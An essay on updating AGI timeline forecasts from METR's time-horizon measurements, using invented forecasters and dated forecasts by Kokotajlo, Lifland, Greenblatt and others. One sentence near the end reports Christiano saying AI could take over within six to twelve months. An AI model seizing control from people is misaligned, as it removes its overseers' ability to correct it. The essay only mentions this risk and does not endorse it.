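| Forecaster | Prior: superexponential, four months, seven months | Posterior, same order | AGI by 2027, before | AGI by 2027, after |
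|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60%, 20%, 20% | 52%, 41%, 7% | 51% | 48% |
| Ben | 20%, 35%, 45% | 16%, 69%, 15% | 22% | 24% |
| Chloe | 5%, 15%, 80% | 7%, 49%, 44% | 8% | 14% |

A person becomes more confident in a hypothesis when the evidence is more likely under that hypothesis than they had thought it was overall. Under superexponential growth, the shift had a 25% chance. Ana had expected faster growth than METR found and gave the shift a 29% chance overall, so she becomes less confident in superexponential growth. Chloe had expected slower growth than METR found, because she was fairly sure of seven-month growth. She gave the shift only an 18% chance, so she becomes more confident in superexponential growth. Ben becomes slightly less confident in superexponential growth, but so much more confident in steady four-month growth that his forecast hardly changes.

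Ana, Ben and Chloe agree about the evidence more than these small, mixed changes suggest. All three now consider steady four-month growth much more likely than before, and Chloe's weight on it has more than tripled. Most of this shift doesn't show up in their forecasts for AGI by 2027, because four-month growth rarely leads to AGI that early.

The example also illustrates Greenblatt's probable objection to Newman. If Chloe had looked for the shift and METR hadn't found it, her forecast would have fallen from 7.9% to 6.5%. The two possible forecasts, 13.8% and 6.5%, average to exactly 7.9% when weighted by how likely she thought each result was. A forecaster can't reasonably expect to update in the same direction whatever the evidence turns out to be.

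### How fragile the split is

Whether a forecast rises or falls depends on whether the hypotheses that make the evidence more likely also make AGI more likely. If the evidence is more probable the faster growth is, everyone who gives some weight to each hypothesis raises their forecast, and if it is less probable the faster growth is, they all lower it. Forecasters can move in opposite directions only when the evidence is most or least probable under the middle hypothesis, as it is here.

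The direction of Ana's update is especially easy to reverse. With the other numbers unchanged, she moves down only if the probability of the shift under superexponential growth is below 0.31, and Ben moves up only if it is above 0.21. Lifland's pattern therefore requires a probability between 0.21 and 0.31, and nobody can estimate it to within 0.1.

Arguably it should even be as high as the likelihood for steady four-month growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to METR's later data and finds that a plain exponential and two superexponential curves match it about equally well. The fourth curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior. The post concludes that the choice of curve depends mainly on the forecaster's priors. That choice greatly affects the forecast. The exponential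 reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032, while one of the superexponential curves reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029.

If the shift had a probability of 0.6 under both superexponential growth and steady four-month growth, Ana's estimate would rise to 61%, Ben's to 34% and Chloe's to 20%. Lifland would then have been wrong about people who start at 50%.

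The best defence of Lifland is that two curves can fit the data equally well without being equally likely. A curve with an extra adjustable parameter can match more outcomes, so it gave each one less probability before the data came in. The superexponential curves that fit well may also be too mild to bring AGI by 2027. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* compared two sets of assumptions in the AI Futures Project's model. With settings chosen to match AI 2027, each doubling takes 15% less effective compute growth than the last, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. With the default settings, including a reduction of 8% instead of 15%, it arrives in July 2034.

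Splitting Ana's main hypothesis shows how much this matters. Suppose she gives 50% to strongly superexponential growth, which brings AGI by 2027 with probability 0.9 and makes the shift only 20% likely. She gives the other 10% to a mild version, which brings AGI by 2027 with probability 0.3 and makes the shift 50% likely. The weighted averages match the original 0.8 and 0.25, so her starting forecast is still 51%. But the evidence now also moves weight from the strong version to the mild one, and she ends at 43% instead of 48%. A forecast for a particular year therefore needs to separate strong from mild superexponential growth.

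Lifland's own forecast is another example. In 2025 his timelines model gave superexponential growth a 45% weight. If he had thought such growth had an 80% chance of bringing AGI by 2027, his forecast for AGI by then would have been at least 36%, but he reported 20 to 25%. He evidently expected much of that growth to come later.

All three forecasters would have raised their probability of superexponential growth if there had been evidence that the doubling time was still falling. Suppose METR had found it dropping steadily from seven months to four and then to two, and that this finding had a probability of 0.5 under superexponential growth, 0.1 under steady four-month growth and 0.05 under steady seven-month growth. Ana would have gone to 74%, Ben to 54% and Chloe to 29%. Redwood Research believes that easily checked software tasks already show superexponential growth, but the few long projects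 behind that belief are too little evidence for so large a likelihood ratio.

Later data give at most weak evidence of a bend in the trend. In a reply to the reanalysis of METR's data, Korenblit compared a line that steepens in early 2024 with a straight line. The bent line got 64% of the statistical weight and the straight line 36%, which he called "a lean, not a clear win". Even if those weights were read as probabilities, the likelihood ratio would be less than two. A single bend is also what a switch to a faster exponential would produce, so it would not support Ana's favourite hypothesis.

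A discussion in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Witkin, the critic of METR's graph, as claiming that "the proper update is zero". That holds for every prior only if the graph is equally probable under every hypothesis or the doubling time has no bearing on when AGI arrives. Witkin's complaint that the tasks are contrived is closer to the second condition. The position is coherent, but it is a strong claim. Someone who gives it a 50% chance of being right should make half the update, so Chloe would go up by three percentage points instead of six.

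The AI Futures Project's forecasts now depend less on this question. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) can forecast the Automated Coder from how much AI speeds up coding, because the forecasters are much less uncertain about the speed-up required than about the time horizon required. They expect the speed-up to grow somewhat superexponentially too, but this superexponential growth affects the forecast date far less.

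### Common errors in updating

People often update on news that their forecast already accounts for. If someone gave a result a 90% chance, seeing it can raise their probability for any hypothesis by at most a ninth, for example from 20% to about 22%. AI 2027's timelines model started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a measurement of about four months should barely have moved anyone who believed that model.

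Forecasters can make the same mistake with benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, whose median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025. The best score rose from 2% when the survey opened to 40.7%, but the median forecaster had expected this large rise and so had almost no reason to update. People who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 also forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, so the scores are weak evidence about which group is right. As Epoch AI points out, some people have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards such AI, and they may expect the scores to rise just as fast.

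Forecasters can also mistake a change in METR's measurements for a change in AI. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR revised its tasks, though the model itself had not changed. The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a month. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction in the other direction, a fix to the curve fitting that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which made the trend slightly flatter.

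A forecaster should respond to such revisions by returning to the original prior and replacing the likelihoods from the old measurements with those from the new ones. Multiplying the new likelihoods into a forecast that already includes the old ones counts much of the same evidence twice.

Counting the same evidence twice can badly distort a forecast. If Chloe hears about the shift from METR and then again from an article about METR, and updates both times, her probability for steady seven-month growth drops from 80% to 12%, when it should drop only to 44%. The same mistake would lower Ana's forecast for AGI by 2027 to 37%. It is easier to make with the reanalysis that also gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, which isn't independent confirmation because it uses METR's data. Results from new models also add less evidence than they seem to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR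 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, so an oddity in a few of those tasks would have affected the results of every leading model that year.

Someone in Newman's thread described handling overlapping data more sensibly. They moved towards shorter timelines after seeing a draft of METR's results that showed only the recent trend, then moved most of the way back after seeing the trend since 2019. The recent models are part of the longer series, so a forecaster should reach the same forecast whether they see the series all at once or in two steps.

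A forecaster can easily count AI's help with research twice. The four-month trend already includes whatever help researchers got from AI during the period it covers. A forecaster who starts from four months and then shortens the doubling time to allow for AI assistants should adjust only for help beyond what the trend already includes.

A single model that beats the trend is consistent with either a one-time jump in the time horizon or a shorter doubling time, and these change a forecast by different amounts. If the model has twice the horizon that the old trend predicted, and the horizon then keeps doubling every seven months, every later milestone comes seven months sooner. If the doubling time itself drops to four months, the wait for one-month tasks, starting from one hour, falls by 22 months, and the wait for longer tasks falls by more.

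The confusion affects sceptics too. The reanalysis concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty. METR researchers disputed this in the comments, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. But even the tenfold cut delays the forecasts by only 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve, because it lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

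Finally, people tend to treat the measurements as more exact than they are, a problem described in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). Imprecise evidence distinguishes less well between the hypotheses, so its likelihood ratios should be closer to one. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is an extreme case. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. This gives 444 billion minutes, or nearly four million working years, but the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36 minutes if properly motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. A result that depends so heavily on one uncertain assumption should hardly move a forecast, even though the larger figure, taken at face value, would be powerful evidence that horizons are growing rapidly towards infinity.

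### How the cause changes the update

The main example used only the shift in doubling time. Evidence about what caused the shift changes the likelihoods, and sometimes the direction of the update. The table gives each forecaster's chance of AGI by 2027 after updating from their original prior.

| What the evidence suggests | Likelihoods: superexponential, four months, seven months | Ana (from 51%) | Ben (from 22%) | Chloe (from 8%) |
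|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | 0.25, 0.6, 0.1 | 48% | 24% | 14% |
| A temporary boost was likely anyway | 0.25, 0.6, 0.4 | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| A lasting change to a faster steady rate | 0.1, 0.6, 0.05 | 35% | 19% | 14% |
| AI research automation caused the shift | 0.15, 0.18, 0.015 | 60% | 34% | 22% |

If reinforcement learning was bound to speed up progress temporarily, a stretch of four-month doubling is no longer surprising even if the long-run doubling time is seven months. In the table, this raises the likelihood under seven-month growth from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers all three forecasts. Chloe's forecast needs a correction, though, because the gains from the speedup last. If they double the chance of AGI by 2027 under seven-month growth, from 2% to 4%, her forecast ends at 9%, which is a slight increase after all.

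Growing spending on inference, the computing power used to run a trained model, could also produce a temporary boost. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the horizon does. If the horizon doubles every four months and the cost every three, having a model do an hour's worth of human work gets twice as expensive each year, and at some point people will stop paying for it. If the cost doubles only every six months, the same work gets half as expensive each year, and spending doesn't limit the trend. Evidence that the cost doubles more slowly than the horizon would make a temporary boost less likely and restore most of the original update.

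Evidence for a steady four-month doubling time lowers Ana's probability of AGI by 2027 the most, because she had expected acceleration and a steady four months is too slow to get there. Chloe still raises her probability, because she didn't expect the doubling time to stay below seven months.

Feedback from AI research automation is the only cause in the table that raises all three. The likelihoods there assume that someone finds good evidence that AI caused the shift. They treat that finding as twice as probable under superexponential growth as under steady four-month growth, and four times as probable as under seven-month growth. The ratio of two is modest because a feedback loop too weak to make growth superexponential can still lead to a faster steady rate. A forecaster who thinks nearly all such loops are weak should use a ratio closer to one, in which case evidence of automation would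 barely favour superexponential growth over steady four-month growth.

This row of the table is also hypothetical for the 2024 shift, which came before AI did much research. METR later found that AI drove most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but that finding concerns progress since October 2025. A forecaster should assign the finding separate likelihoods, and any estimate of the chance of AGI by 2027 must by then account for the two years that have passed without AGI.

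## Comparing updates between forecasters with short and long timelines

Forecasters usually report their updates in years, such as moving their median for AGI from 2032 to 2030. Comparing these changes is a poor way to judge how strongly two forecasters reacted to the same evidence, because a faster trend takes more years off a long timeline than off a short one.

Suppose someone expects AGI after $n$ more doublings of the time horizon, each taking $D$ months, plus $F$ months of delay that has nothing to do with the trend:

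$$T = nD + F$$

When the doubling time $D$ falls from seven months to four, the wait shrinks by $3n$ months, which is three sevenths of the part that depends on the trend. If the whole wait depends on the trend, a forecaster who expected AGI in four years cuts 1.7 years and one who expected it in 20 years cuts 8.6, which is the same fraction of each forecast. If only five of the 20 years depend on the trend, the second forecaster cuts 2.1 years and still expects to wait almost 18.

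That last case is the realistic one. Twenty years at seven months per doubling is 34 doublings, which would lengthen a one-hour horizon to more than eight million working years, and hardly anyone thinks AGI requires that. People with long timelines mostly expect delays from other sources, such as work outside software, a slowdown in computing power or a missing breakthrough. A sceptic who shortens their timeline by only two years may therefore have fully accepted the faster trend.

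The passage of time also shifts forecast dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each month, and their median is four years away. After a year with no AGI and no news, their median is still four years away, so the date is now a year later. They would need some evidence of faster progress to keep the original date.

A median also leaves out most of a forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave the dates by which they thought the Automated Coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Their 10% dates are five months apart (January and June 2027), their medians 26 months apart (November 2027 and January 2030), and their 90% dates 40 years apart (April 2030 and October 2070). News can change these gaps by different amounts. When asked whether another year of data would reduce uncertainty, the AI Futures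 Project replied that signs of shorter timelines probably would, but signs of longer ones could increase it by spreading the probability over many more years.

### Probabilities, odds and likelihoods

Asking every forecaster for the probability of AGI by a fixed date avoids some of these problems, but percentage points are a misleading measure of changes in small probabilities. Going from 1% to 2% looks trivial and going from 33% to 50% looks large, yet both roughly double the odds, $p/(1-p)$. It is therefore better to compare updates using odds, though odds still depend on the prior.

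The three invented forecasters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, agreed on how probable the shift in doubling time was under each hypothesis. The table shows their updates on three measures.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of AGI by 2027, in percentage points | −4 | +2 | +6 |
| Factor by which the odds of AGI by 2027 change | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.87 |
| Factor by which the odds of four-month over seven-month growth change | 6 | 6 | 6 |

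The second row varies because "AGI by 2027" is a bundle of hypotheses. Writing $A$ for AGI by 2027 and $E$ for the evidence, the odds change by the factor

$$\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}, \qquad P(E\mid A)=\sum_i P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i\mid A)$$

The weights $P(H_i\mid A)$ describe how a forecaster thinks AGI by 2027 would come about, and they depend on the forecaster's prior. Superexponential growth accounts for 93% of Ana's probability of AGI by 2027 but only half of Chloe's. For Ana, the shift is slightly less likely if AGI is coming by 2027 (27%) than if it isn't (31%). For Chloe, the shift is almost twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2027 (32%) as if it isn't (17%).

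Evidence changes the odds between two single hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, whatever the prior. All three forecasters accepted the same ratio, 0.6 to 0.1. Likelihoods are therefore the only part of an update that two people can compare directly. People who assign different likelihoods disagree about what the evidence means. If their likelihoods match but their forecasts still move differently, the difference comes from their priors.

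Forecasters seldom publish likelihoods, but Greenblatt came close to providing a useful substitute in August 2025, when he listed his main disagreements with Kokotajlo for Redwood Research. One was whether superexponential growth would make doublings average twice as fast as the 170 days he expected, before AI reached one-month tasks at 80% reliability. He gave this a 10 to 15% chance and thought Kokotajlo gave it about 35%. Readers can use these priors to work out the effect of new data. For example, a measurement three times as likely under this hypothesis as under its alternatives would raise Kokotajlo's probability from 35% to 62%, and Greenblatt's from 12.5%, the midpoint of his range, to 30%.

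### A record of changed forecasts

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt have published enough dated forecasts to compare. The title of AI 2027 is a poor starting point. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but no longer was when it came out.

The newest forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on November 10. It forecasts the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

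| Date | Forecaster | Evidence | View before | View after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | GPT-5, and no very large jump in 2025 | Full automation of AI research: 25% by start of 2029, 50% by start of 2033 | 15% and 45% |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | A rebuilt model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated | The AI 2027 model's date for full coding automation | About 3 to 5 years later |
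| Early 2026 | Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and very large software projects | Full automation of AI research: about 15% by end of 2028 | About 26% |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Faster time-horizon trend, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Faster time-horizon trend | Automated Coder: early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Coding uplift, revenue, comparison with AI 2027 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | November 2027 |
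| August 2026 | Lifland | Coding uplift, revenue | Automated Coder: mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |

In his first update, Greenblatt moved his timeline later even though METR's doubling time had shortened in 2025. He had started the year thinking that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's was under two and a half hours. He thought a fast doubling time was some reason to raise his probability for 2033, but that the absence of a much faster one outweighed it. Ana lowered her forecast for the same reason.

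His second update nearly reversed the first. His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and then to 26%, which multiplied the odds by 0.53 and then by 2. But the deadline was four years away when he said 25% and less than three when he said 26%, so he now expected a faster pace. The headline figure in his 2026 post was slightly higher, at 30%, because it was for a weaker milestone. Redwood Research gives that figure for "parity", the point at which a company would rather lose every human working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing the 30% with the earlier 15% would overstate the change in odds, giving a factor of 2.4 instead of 2.

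The doubling time explains only part of that second update. A reader calculated that with a 125-day doubling time at 80% reliability, AI would reach one-month tasks about six months sooner than Greenblatt had forecast in August 2025, but his median for full automation had moved up by about two years, to early 2031. Greenblatt replied that he also expected more acceleration from AI and an earlier start to superexponential growth. He had first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but found he was close to Lifland when he checked his numbers. Differences of a few months between such medians are probably not worth explaining.

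The December 2025 row records a change in a model, which may not match a change in anyone's beliefs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. METR's assessment of Anthropic later provided some evidence against this assumption about feedback from automation.

### The April 2026 update

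Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier in April 2026, but Kokotajlo's update was larger as a share of the time remaining. His remaining time fell by 37%, from about 43 months to 27, while Lifland's fell by 27%, from about 70 months to 51.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both previously put the current doubling time at 5.5 months, between METR's old estimate and its newer one. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. The AI Futures Project says they did so because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, new models had stayed on the fast path, and the two had re-examined the older data. If the whole wait shrank in proportion to the doubling time, it would be 12 months shorter for Kokotajlo and 13 for Lifland. That would account for most of the shift in both forecasts, but it probably overstates the effect because some of the wait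 depends on other things.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at a constant four months each. On a superexponential path they would take less time, because each doubling is shorter than the one before and these are the final ones. The update reports no such change for Lifland.

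A forecaster can expect a milestone sooner because time horizons are growing faster or because the milestone requires a shorter horizon than previously thought. METR's measurements are evidence about the growth rate, but only experience of what models can do at a given horizon is evidence about the horizon required. Opus 4.6 influenced both of Kokotajlo's estimates, which is fine if the model was more useful than its measured horizon would suggest. If he was impressed by the same abilities that gave it a long measured horizon, he counted some of the evidence twice.

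The update also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner than the group did. The argument was that if nobody at those companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so it must count slightly in favour that some do. This is sound, but such statements should move a forecast only a little, because there would be some optimists in almost any case.

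A reader then asked the AI Futures Project what would change its forecasts next. The group answered that an obviously superexponential time-horizon trend would shorten its timelines a lot, and that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up coding would be a significantly better guide than time horizons. It turned to coding speedup in August.

### From coding speed to a date

The August method takes the speed-up from AI in coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time of the remainder at five months, and the speed-up at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. His overall median was November 2027. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The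 group hadn't made clear whether its April forecasts assumed this too, so the two sets of dates aren't strictly comparable.

Kokotajlo estimated five months, rather than the about 3.5 months implied by surveys of Anthropic's staff, because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

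The group described its timelines as only slightly shorter. That fits Lifland, whose wait fell by about a tenth, better than Kokotajlo, whose wait fell by a third, from 22 months to 15. Their medians were a little over two years apart in both December and August, but Lifland's wait went from about 1.6 times as long as Kokotajlo's to 2.7 times as long. Lifland has argued that neither the difference in years nor the ratio captures how much a gap matters. If one person expected a milestone tomorrow and another expected it in ten days, the ratio would be ten, yet they should make the same plans. But a one-year gap matters more when the milestone is six months away than when it is ten years away.

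### Reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, produced the largest recent updates. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thought a naive reading implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. In the spring, her median forecast for AI research parity was early 2030.

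Five days after METR published, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI help, a level that AI 2027 had placed five months later. This greatly surprised them. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but they doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

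This was a large change for Lifland. In August he had put the chance of an Automated Coder at 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, so his chance for a harder milestone by the end of 2027 can't have been much above 20%. Going from 20% to just over 50% means multiplying the odds by at least four. Kokotajlo started higher, so his odds rose by a smaller factor.

The August method shows why one report could do this. If the present speed-up is 10, as Cotra infers for research labour at Anthropic, the remainder has to grow only from 9 to 19. At five months per doubling, that takes about five months and gives April 2027. If the speed-up is 1.7, as OpenAI researchers' answers about giving up staff imply, the same calculation gives late 2028. Most of the year and a half between these dates comes from disagreement about the present speed-up, which better measurements could settle. The November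 forecasts therefore depend heavily on METR's estimate being about right. A fourfold change in odds is a lot to base on that estimate, because METR itself considers a much smaller acceleration plausible and outsiders can't see most of its best evidence.

Zvi reported only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He thought anyone who made a large update now was probably right to, but had been wrong before. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. For someone who already believed the system card, METR added little beyond a higher estimate, about 2 instead of 1.5, and confirmation from an outside group.

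Zvi's criticism is fair when applied to people who had ignored the system card, but a large update doesn't by itself show an earlier mistake. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will still happen about one time in ten, and each will be a big surprise. An earlier mistake is more likely if the same people are repeatedly surprised in the same direction.

The forecasters' final positions are also closer than their reactions suggest. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. That isn't far from the AI Futures Project's view, although he called his update minor and the group called for urgency. He also worries that some people go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The alignment researcher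 Paul Christiano went further than either Zvi or the group. By Zvi's account, he said that AI could take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

Naam hardly moved towards shorter timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written later in November, he argues that the records of real work at OpenAI and Google should move forecasters towards longer timelines. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable detail. The strongest evidence for a large update and the strongest evidence against one come from different companies. Both sets of evidence could be accurate if Anthropic gets more from its agents than OpenAI does, or if Anthropic's models improve faster on benchmarks than at messy work. Records from Anthropic as detailed as OpenAI's would help to show which explanation is right.

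### Who had been too slow

Past forecasts offer some evidence about whose priors were better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts on October 24, two weeks before METR's report. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

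Todd included his own forecasts, most of which he made for a forecasting panel he had joined in August 2025.

| Quantity | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
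| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours for most | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% for most | Interval included the result | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for superforecasters | $225 billion for leading companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon row shows how quickly forecasters expected the horizon to double. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes when it came out in August 2025. Growth from there to three hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about six months, and growth to six hours implies about four and a half. If the panel made its forecasts around August, most of its members still expected something close to METR's old trend, while Todd was already close to the new one. The horizon reached three hours after eight months, doubling about every three months.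 METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 explains some of the difference, because it raised GPT-5's score.

Todd gives much the same explanation for his earlier errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the slower earlier trend. Progress stayed on the faster trend. His approach was a reasonable response to uncertainty and would have looked good if the trend had reverted. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb much sooner than it seems.

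Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to such a problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Under the usual rule for comparing forecasts, someone who had said 35% would get five times as much credit as Todd for that result.

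Multiplying such factors across the whole table would be a mistake. Most of the forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so someone who guessed right about that gets several rows right at once, and the table provides perhaps two or three independent tests. "Almost everyone" also depends on who answers the survey, since the people Epoch AI surveyed predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly.

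AI 2027 did well by this standard. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the August update raised the figure to between 70 and 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also use this pace to forecast, by stretching the rest of the scenario to match. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI take over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, this would take 32 months and happen in late 2027. But the date depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging by category gave a pace of 58 to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. A pace of 58% puts the same event in spring 2028, and 84% puts it in spring 2027.

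A good record on such questions is evidence that a forecaster is right about how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence that they are right about how far it has to go. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power AGI would take to train and when developers could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, its premises about what drives progress held up impressively, but its date in the 2050s now looks about 20 years too late. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median only from 2053 to 2043.

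Forecasters can also be right about capability without being right about its effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that those who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, and he finds the lack of economic disruption more puzzling as a result. But Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, so the evidence on that question does not count against long timelines.

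Greenblatt's second disagreement with Kokotajlo in August 2025 was about how long it would take to automate research engineering fully once AI could do one-month tasks at 80% reliability. Greenblatt thought it would take roughly two more years, even with AI speeding up the work. No benchmark result so far tests that estimate, because the two years begin only when AI can do one-month tasks. Kokotajlo's better record on the pace of progress is some reason to trust him here too, but only to the extent that the same judgement produced both forecasts.
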